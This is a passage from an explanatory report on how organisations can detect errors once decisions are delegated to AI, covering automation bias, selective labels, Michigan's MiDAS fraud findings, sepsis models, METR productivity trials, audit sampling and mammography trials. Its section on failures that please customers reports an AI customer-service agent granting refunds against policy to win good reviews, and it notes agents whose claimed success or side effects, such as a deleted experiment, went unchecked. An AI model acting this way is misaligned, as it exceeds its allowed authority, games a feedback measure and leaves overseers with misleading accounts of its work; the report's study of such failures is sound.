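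These rules address some causes of missed errors better than others. Article 26 deals directly with authority and training. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions rare errors or sets a minimum time for each case, and it isn't clear that awareness of automation bias does much to prevent it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it didn't remove the problem. Epping's students likewise knew how rare the cancerous cells were and still missed half of them.

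### Whether oversight rules provide control

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the system and the company that built it.

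Passi and Singh reach a similar diagnosis for AI agents. They argue that oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it is doing, controlling what it may do, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a reviewer with a pause button still has to know when to press it. Yet the builders they observed put most of their effort into buttons and approval requests, which are easier to add than a readable account of the agent's work. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They want deployers to give reviewers dedicated time and to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting a system. They did their fieldwork in a laboratory whose researchers study agents professionally, so it is better evidence of how demanding good oversight is than of how often ordinary users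 fail at it.

Human reviewers can still help, because they often know things that the system doesn't. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's risk tool to show wrong scores for some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each case, which may be how they recognised that a score made no sense. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, so the study doesn't prove that the staff's final decisions were right. But it provides evidence of how people respond to unplanned errors in real work, which laboratory studies of automation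 bias can't provide.

A person can also listen to an applicant's explanation, give reasons for the decision and answer for it. These are arguments for making someone responsible even if they catch few errors, provided they have the power to change the outcome.

Organisations can also design the review process and measure whether it works. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six cases. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a reliability rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning,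 though the estimate is uncertain (1.4 to 13.9 points). In practice, far fewer than half of the recommendations would be wrong, and the light could be green when all the models make the same error.

Epping and colleagues changed the feedback reviewers receive. They used a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Of the unlabelled blood cells, 20% were cancerous, and images with known answers were mixed in to show people how they were doing. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images, even though these were no more common than before. Fewer misses usually mean more false alarms, so the change suits tasks in which a miss does more damage than a false alarm.

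What reviewers see, and when, may also matter. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the popular practice of giving people only the questions the AI is unsure about. The AI was wrong on 76 of 122 such questions, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. An organisation could hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a view. The experts who assessed tumor cells worked in that order and seldom gave up a correct judgment, but the tasks are too different to attribute this to the order alone.

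Sensible designs can also fail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* introduced a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the interface by asking reviewers whether they liked it would probably have kept it.

Green would let a public agency rely on human oversight only if, before adopting an algorithm, it justified the choice and produced evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could reject the plan. People who defend human review because it can be tested have little reason to object. The two sides disagree mostly about what to do until such a requirement exists, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its reviewers miss.

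## What an organisation stops seeing once decisions are delegated

To measure how many errors its reviewers miss, an organisation needs some cases in which it knows the right answer. When people make the decisions, they find such cases in their ordinary work. A clerk phones a claimant and learns that a suspicious payment was a typing mistake, or two clerks disagree about a file and look into it. When a system takes over, these checks often stop, and the organisation can have a high error rate but few recorded errors.

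### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Its records therefore include the bad loans it should have refused, but not the good loans it should have made. *Selective labels* are outcome data that exist only for some decisions, because the decision determines what anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

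When human loan officers make the decisions, a lender also doesn't learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid. But officers rarely all apply the same standard, so some applicants whom one officer would refuse get a loan from another. Whether they repay is evidence about the people the stricter officer refuses. Researchers have used such differences between decision-makers to evaluate decisions, according to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which deals with a similar problem in predicting whether neurological patients will recover. A single model with a fixed threshold applies the same standard to everyone, so the lender loses this evidence.

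Retraining on only the approved loans may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which retraining can leave a model arbitrarily far from the one the lender would settle on if it saw every outcome. The models in the example accept only one type of applicant, and every accepted applicant has the same outcome, so each new batch of data matches the model's predictions, however wrong the model is about everyone else. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how far real credit models drift.

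Lenders know about the gap, but filling it is expensive. They would have to lend to a random sample of applicants, including high-risk ones they would normally refuse (*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, 2019). The cheaper alternative is to guess how the refused applicants would have behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) found that such guesses improved credit models only modestly. Correcting the estimate of a model's performance on all applicants was more useful. When the lender used the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%.

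Some databases record missing information as a definite answer. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes data in which patients who were never tested for a disease have the same entry as those who tested negative. If doctors test one group less often than another, the first group will look healthier in the records, and a model trained on those records will predict that it is healthier.

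Even when an outcome arrives, it may come too late. Suppose a lender replaces its model every six months and has to wait two years to see whether a loan goes bad. It will be starting on its fifth model when results for the first begin to come in.

### When the recorded cases point the wrong way

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that some models trained on selective labels were worse than guessing for patients without labels. The models estimate heart risk from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors use catheterization to examine the coronary arteries directly, but it is invasive, so they do it only for patients they already suspect of having heart disease. In the emergency department data, catheterization followed 2,437 visits. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither catheterization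 nor a stress test.

The team trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 for catheterized patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the untested patients, the team looked instead at who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The models scored 0.381 to 0.478, which means they tended to rate patients who had an event as safer than those who did not.

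Schubert and colleagues attribute this to heart disease that doesn't show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG gets the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result, and the model is given neither. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Doctors test 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they test 60% of those with hidden disease, because of their symptoms, and 4% of the rest.

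| Invented example | 1,000 patients with a normal ECG | 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 50 | 300 |
| Tested | 68 | 800 |
| Tested and have the disease | 30 | 240 |
| Share with disease among the tested | 44% | 30% |
| Share with disease among the untested | 2% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that a normal ECG goes with more disease in that group, although a normal ECG goes with less disease among the untested patients.

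To test the explanation, the team used data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, to train more models, each for a different heart condition, and applied them to the untested patients. The models for two kinds of heart attack that leave clear signs on an ECG scored 0.693 and 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients this model rated least at risk, 34.3% had a major event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

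The model for a third kind of heart attack fits this pattern less well, because it scored 0.680 even though that kind can also leave the ECG normal. Some of the drop between tested and untested patients may also come from comparing two different outcomes, since a major event can have causes other than the disease the doctors missed. Still, a hospital that evaluated these models in the obvious way, on patients with a confirmed answer, would have seen only the good scores.

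### Accusations that stand unless someone overturns them

Heart patients don't dispute their risk scores, but people accused of fraud can dispute the accusation, and their disputes should produce evidence of errors. The amount of evidence depends on how many people dispute an accusation and win.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. A system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That gives 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so about 85% of the flags are wrong. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so even a fairly low error rate on honest claims produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

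Now suppose that a tenth of the wrongly accused win an appeal, and the agency records every other flagged claim as fraud.

| Invented example | In fact | In the agency's records |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 5,355 |
| Wrong flags | 4,950 of 5,850 (85%) | 495 of 5,850 (8%) |
| Fraudulent claims the system missed | 100 | 0 |

According to these records, the system is right 92% of the time and catches all the fraud. Fraud also appears more than five times as common as it really is, which would seem to justify buying more fraud detection. If the agency trains its next system on the same records, the training data will include 4,455 honest claims labelled as fraud.

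A high success rate on appeal is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the error rate. If 495 innocent claimants appeal and win, and 45 of the 900 guilty claimants appeal and lose, then 495 of 540 appeals succeed, or 92%. That is close to the true error rate only because few guilty people appealed. If all 900 had appealed and lost, the figure would be 35%.

Many people will never appeal. Some don't receive the notice or miss the deadline, and others pay because appealing would cost more. In other settings, people don't know there is anything to contest. If a screening system wrongly rejects a job applicant, they may get the same email as everyone else it rejects.

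### Michigan's fraud findings

Something similar happened in Michigan, where the Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS applied rules that people had written rather than machine learning, but it is relevant here because the agency let it decide cases by itself. GovTech reports that until August 2015, MiDAS issued fraud findings without human backup, on cases dating back as far as 2007.

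Many people learned they had been accused of fraud when they received a bill. Theresa Martin told Northern Express that she had received a letter saying she owed the state almost $9,000 (*Unemployed and Under Attack*, 2016). People had 30 days to contest a finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from their wages or tax refunds, according to Michigan Public (2016). Contesting a finding about a 2007 claim could mean proving one's honesty with pay records at least six years old.

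People outside the system exposed the errors. Claimants complained and hired lawyers, and one of the lawyers filed a lawsuit in 2015. In 2016, the state's Auditor General reported that many people had never received notice of the accusation and that only 8% of the fraud findings survived appeal. (This 8% is what remains after the 92% of successful appeals in the example, not the 8% in the table.) Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for a review of all the cases.

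The first results, released in December 2016, covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, involved no fraud. Like the 85% in the example, this is the share of accusations that were false, not the share of all unemployment claims that MiDAS got wrong. It covers only findings that the computer had made alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

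The agency then reviewed about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. GovTech describes the error rate for these as lower but still significant. The difference doesn't show how much the staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases, and some may have approved findings out of habit. When the review ended in August 2017, the count of people falsely accused had reached about 44,000, according to WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017).

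Nearly four years had passed since the launch. The state had already changed its policy in 2015 to require employees to review and issue fraud findings. But according to a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the 2016 figures were the first indication of how widespread the false accusations were. The agency had therefore changed the process more than a year before the public, at least, had any idea how many people had been falsely accused.

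Reversing a finding also didn't always undo its effects. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 on a woman who said the agency had cleared her of fraud. The agency was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for a debt of almost $2,600, and had intercepted a tax refund in 2017. Once other parts of an organisation have acted on a wrong entry, someone has to find and correct each consequence separately.

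The state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court later ruled that the victims could sue the state, as The Blaze reports.

### A sepsis model that few hospitals checked

In Michigan, the agency had to reopen old cases to find out who had committed fraud. Hospitals can more easily check predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Most patients who develop it become visibly ill and doctors record the diagnosis, so a hospital can compare a model's predictions with what happened. Yet health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

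The best-known tool comes from Epic, which sells electronic health record software. Epic built the first version with data from three health systems and reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same scale as above. An external validation in 2021 covered 38,455 hospitalisations at a large academic health system and found a score of 0.63 (Lobentanzer, 2026, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*). At the threshold for sending an alert, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* adds that only 12% of its alerts were correct. So for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms.

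Doctors who worked with the model would have noticed its false alarms. The 67 patients it missed were harder to recognise as failures of the model, because a doctor who diagnoses sepsis without an alert is doing their usual work. To find these failures, someone had to count the sepsis cases in which no alert came.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external evaluations of this version produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83. The model could therefore perform as well as Epic reported at some hospitals, but a hospital couldn't know in advance whether it was one of them. Results also depend on how a study uses the model's scores. The model updates a patient's score throughout their stay, and a study that takes only the highest score may give credit for a warning that came too late to help. Results also vary with the definition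 of sepsis researchers use, because there is no definitive test for it.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it uses a newer definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. The multicenter validation tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much better than 0.63, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the hospitals and probably the definitions differ. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were still false. The study recommends that each hospital run its own validation.

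The University of Colorado's hospitals licensed the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2017 and compared it with the early-warning score their staff already used, according to *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019). The comparison was possible because the older program was still running. If a hospital switches off its old process as soon as the new one starts, it can still measure how often the new one is right, but it will struggle to show whether patients are better off.

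### A failure that pleases everyone it affects

Customers have little reason to report errors that benefit them, unlike the people wrongly accused in Michigan. In March 2026, CNBC relayed an account from IBM of an AI customer-service agent that approved a refund against company policy. The customer left a good review, and the agent then kept granting such refunds to get more good reviews. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, a blog post about the CNBC article, writes that this went on for weeks.

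This is IBM's account, not an independent finding, and IBM has an interest in such stories because it sells software for overseeing AI systems. The duration in particular is second-hand. The same article describes a drinks manufacturer whose system produced far too many cans because it didn't recognise their holiday labels, according to Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*.

If the refund story is accurate, the company's main measure of quality improved as the failure grew, since nobody complains about an undeserved refund. The accounts department could have seen the cost only if someone had compared refunds with the policy. In Advani's study, by contrast, customers given false refunds would eventually notice that the money had not arrived.

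Independent, detailed reports of deployed agents failing unnoticed for long periods are hard to find, but a company that discovers such a failure has little reason to publish it.

### Why feeling faster is weak evidence

An organisation without outcome data can still ask its staff whether the system helps, but the staff, much like the lender, can't see what would have happened otherwise. For example, a programmer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI.

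*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

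| Estimated effect of AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times, and dozens of hours of experience with the tools barely changed their minds.

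Screen recordings suggest why the work may have felt faster. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken ease for speed, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether the developers were giving up speed to make the work easier.

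The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and the uncertainty is wide (2% to 39% more time). The gap between impression and measurement matters more here, and its direction varies. In an earlier trial that Lobentanzer cites, programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated their gain at about 35%. Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes, 86.5% of whom thought they were spending less time on documentation. Heavier use was associated with modest savings, but whether a physician perceived a saving had no overall relationship with the measured change. A manager who has only impressions like these can't tell whether they are too high, too low or unrelated to the facts.

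AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, and people now think more highly of them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was a threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Part of the difference may come from tasks that AI makes quick but that matter little, such as making an interactive dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built.

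METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

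A repeat of the trial did not settle how much of the reported gain is real. METR began it in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers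 who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

The experiment therefore had no comparison for the tasks on which AI would probably have saved the most time. This is the selective labels problem again, in an experiment designed to avoid it. METR thinks it likely that AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. A company that wants to measure a tool's effect on its own staff has the best chance while they are still willing to work without it.

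## Audits and checks that can reveal hidden failures

Even when a system handles most of the work, an organisation can estimate how often it is wrong by checking a random sample of finished cases against the facts. An auditor might compare a medical note with the recording of the appointment, or phone a benefit claimant. To avoid automation bias, auditors should reach their own conclusion before they see the system's answer.

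### How many cases to audit

A small audit is enough to expose a very bad system. In Michigan, the first review found no fraud in 93% of the cases where the accusation came from the computer alone. At that rate, a random sample of 20 accusations would have included 18 or 19 false ones.

Rarer errors take more work. If the system is wrong in a share p of cases and auditors recognise every error, the chance of finding at least one error in n random cases is

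1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n cases are right. At an error rate of 1%, 100 cases give a 63% chance of finding an error, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. If auditors recognise only half of the errors, they work as if the error rate were 0.5% and need 598 cases.

An audit that finds no errors only limits how high the error rate is likely to be. By the *rule of three*, if n random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of drawing n correct cases is only about 5%. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 errors a month in an organisation that handles 100,000 cases a month. If auditors recognise only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n.

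Estimating an error rate takes more cases than finding one error, and detecting a change in that rate takes even more. If auditors find six errors in 300 cases, their best estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, they would have to audit about 2,300 cases before the change and as many after it.

These numbers hardly depend on how many cases the organisation handles. An agency with five million claims a year needs to audit about the same 299 cases as one with 50,000, so auditing costs small organisations more relative to their size.

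### Failures concentrated in a small group

Random sampling is a poor way to find failures that affect only a few kinds of case. Suppose a system is wrong in 80% of cases from a group that makes up 0.5% of the total, such as claims written in one language, and is always right elsewhere. The overall error rate is 0.4%, so a random sample of 299 cases would include an error only about 70% of the time. The sample would contain one or two cases from the group on average, so even if auditors found an error, they couldn't tell whether it was a rare slip or a sign that the system fails most people in that group.

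Ten cases drawn from the group would almost certainly include an error, and on average eight would be wrong. Auditors who sample a group heavily must then weight the results by the group's actual share of all cases. If they find eight errors in those ten cases and none in 290 others, the raw error rate is 2.7%, but the estimate for the whole system is 0.005 × 80%, or 0.4%.

Checking results by group requires someone to pick the right group, and often nobody knows where the system fails. The organisation's records are one place to start, because they show the site, equipment, language and type of request. The right group may not be one that people would consider difficult. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 women in five British screening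 services. The system flagged 10.9% of women for recall when their images came from a newer X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% for an older machine from the same manufacturer. Only 4% of the women had been screened on the newer machine.

Auditors can also look for cases the system seems unsure of, such as when two runs give different answers, two unrelated models disagree, or a trained detector flags the case. They might add groups in which an error would do the most damage or people are unlikely to complain. But these choices are guesses about where errors are, so part of the audit should stay fully random. When the random part turns up an error, auditors can draw ten similar cases.

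If auditors check ten cases from a group and all ten are right, they can rule out only error rates above about 26% for that group. Checking fifty groups this way would take 500 cases, and with so many groups, a few will look bad by chance. Testing a fresh sample from the groups that look bad would show whether the problem is real.

### Checking the record instead of the report

When an agent changes records, software can check part of what actually happened in every case. For example, the agent might have to enter the booking number and refund amount in a form. Before the agent's closing message goes out, a separate program looks for that refund in the payment system and holds the message back if there is none. The program has to read the payment system directly, because a status written by the agent is only the agent's own account of what it did.

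Advani calls such independent verification a promising defense because the false-success rate was low in the telecom tasks, though one set of tasks is weak evidence. A benchmark specifies the correct result in advance, but a company seldom can. It can compare the record with the agent's claim and with simple rules, such as a ban on refunds larger than the fare, but someone still has to audit a sample of cases to find out whether customers were entitled to what they received.

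A check that looks only for the requested change will also miss side effects. Rahman and colleagues, for example, found that an agent had deleted an experiment in a run scored as solved. A list of every file the agent created, altered or deleted would have shown the loss, though too late to prevent it.

The main drawback is the engineering work, since each kind of action needs its own check and someone has to maintain it. A real refund can also look missing for several hours if the payment system updates overnight.

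### Errors planted on purpose

Audits measure the system, but an organisation that relies on human reviewers also needs to know how many errors those reviewers miss. It can plant known errors among the cases they review and count how many they catch. Airports have done this for years, using X-ray machines that add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags, typically in 1–4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few planted threats.

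Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Scores needed about 100 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. This held only if the planted threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Screeners' scores on the planted threats also predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 tests in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items.

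A reliability of 0.7, which takes about 100 planted threats, is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted threats and 0.9 about 390, according to their formula for how reliability grows with the number of trials. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of images, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 images and 390 in about 13,400. At that rate, someone who reviews 50 AI-written notes a day would need more than three months of working days to see even 100 planted errors. An organisation that wants only the average miss rate can get it much sooner by pooling its reviewers' results.

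With the miss rate m, it can estimate how many real errors got past them:

undetected errors = errors caught × m / (1 − m)

Suppose reviewers miss 12 of 100 planted errors and catch 44 real ones in the same month. The formula gives about six undetected real errors. If they had missed half of the planted errors, it would give 44. With only 100 planted errors, a measured miss rate of 12% could reflect a true rate from about 6% to 20%.

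Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help because reviewers tend to overlook rare things. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with planted threats. They judged that 34% either had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in a bag. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, and their scores would then overstate how well they detect real weapons.

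Errors that a person invents for an AI-written note could be too obvious in the same way. Reusing errors that earlier audits found in the system's real output would be safer, although those are only the errors that someone noticed. The organisation also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

### Cases decided without the system

None of these methods shows whether the organisation would do better without the system. To find out, it can have people decide a random share of cases, say 2%, without seeing the system's output, and compare the outcomes with those of the other cases. Deciding these cases also helps staff keep skills that reviewers may otherwise lose.

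A lender would also have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, because it can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid, whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lends to 200 of these applicants, chosen at random. Each repaid loan earns $300 and each default loses $1,500, so the lender breaks even if one in six defaults. If 60 default, it loses $90,000 on them and earns $42,000 from the others, for a net loss of $48,000, and learns that it was right to refuse people like them. If only 20 default, it makes a profit of $24,000 and learns that its model has been rejecting good customers.

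Hospitals can check for missed illness by following the people whom the system cleared and seeing who becomes ill, which avoids performing invasive tests on random healthy people. Kelly and colleagues did this with the British mammograms from 2015 and 2016. Of the cancers found at the original screening, the Google system detected 91%. Over 39 months of follow-up, another 336 women were diagnosed between screenings and 789 at their next one. With those included, the system detected 54% of the cancers, while the first human reader had detected 44%.

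The 91% figure overstates performance because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, and those were harder to see. The 54% figure probably understates it, since some of the later cancers may not have been visible, or even present, at the first mammogram. Most of the cancers in the data were found only because someone kept track of women with a normal result.

### The Swedish mammography trial

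The most thorough test of this kind is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which combined a comparison group with follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

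The delegation was partial, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. If every mammogram would otherwise have had two readings, this means nearly nine in ten had only one.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Doctors find these cancers whether or not the software flagged the mammogram as suspicious, so the trial could count mistakes that screening alone would never have recorded.

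| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported reading would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, with roughly 53,000 women in each. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

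The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The women were assigned at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra ones must therefore be cancers that a later screening would have found, or ones that would never have caused symptoms. Finding either kind raises sensitivity equally. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second is *overdiagnosis*, which exposes women to treatment they don't need.

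The trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. One encouraging sign is that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger in size (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

### Other hospitals and later versions

MASAI is strong evidence about one way of using one product in Sweden. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares it with the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the AI-STREAM trial in South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. Cancer detection rose by 29% in MASAI, 4% in ScreenTrustCAD and 13.8% in AI-STREAM. The review calculates a combined increase of 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer cancers detected to 55% more, but advises against using this figure because the trials addressed different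 questions.

An AI system's performance can also depend on the equipment that produces its images. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested an AI system as the sole decision-maker on images from three kinds of machine. Setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the number of mammograms it flagged by nearly a third. Even then, it did worse than the existing process, in which two radiologists read each image and doubtful cases go to a conference.

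Before an AI system affects patients, a hospital can check for such problems by running it silently, so that it processes new cases but nobody acts on its output. Kelly and colleagues did this at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with thresholds based on mammograms from 2016. Within about two weeks, they found that the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They reset the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked images from most to least suspicious about as accurately as before, but the old cut-off no longer suited the new images.

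Software updates raise the same question. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms through two versions of Transpara. The MASAI trial used the older version, 1.7. The newer version, 2.1, became available to clinics in December 2024, over a year before the trial's final results came out.

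Both versions gave their highest risk score to about one mammogram in ten. The newer one gave it to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, up from 642, so it was better overall. But 11 cancers lost the highest score, and in three of those both radiologists had been at least moderately suspicious. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with the highest score went from 90 to 89, but 24 cancers lost that score and 23 gained it. If a clinic used the highest score to decide which mammograms get a second reader, the update would have changed which women benefited.

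These results come from two centers with the same make of X-ray machine, and they don't show what radiologists would have done with the new scores. Still, rerunning an archive of cases with known outcomes takes far less time than another trial, and any organisation with such an archive can do it before each update. It should compare the versions case by case, since the new version can fail on different cases even when the totals are equal. The archive also becomes outdated, as the 2016 thresholds showed, so a silent run on current cases is a useful second step. After the update, the audit count has to start again, because 300 clean cases from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

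### When the truth is expensive, late or disputed

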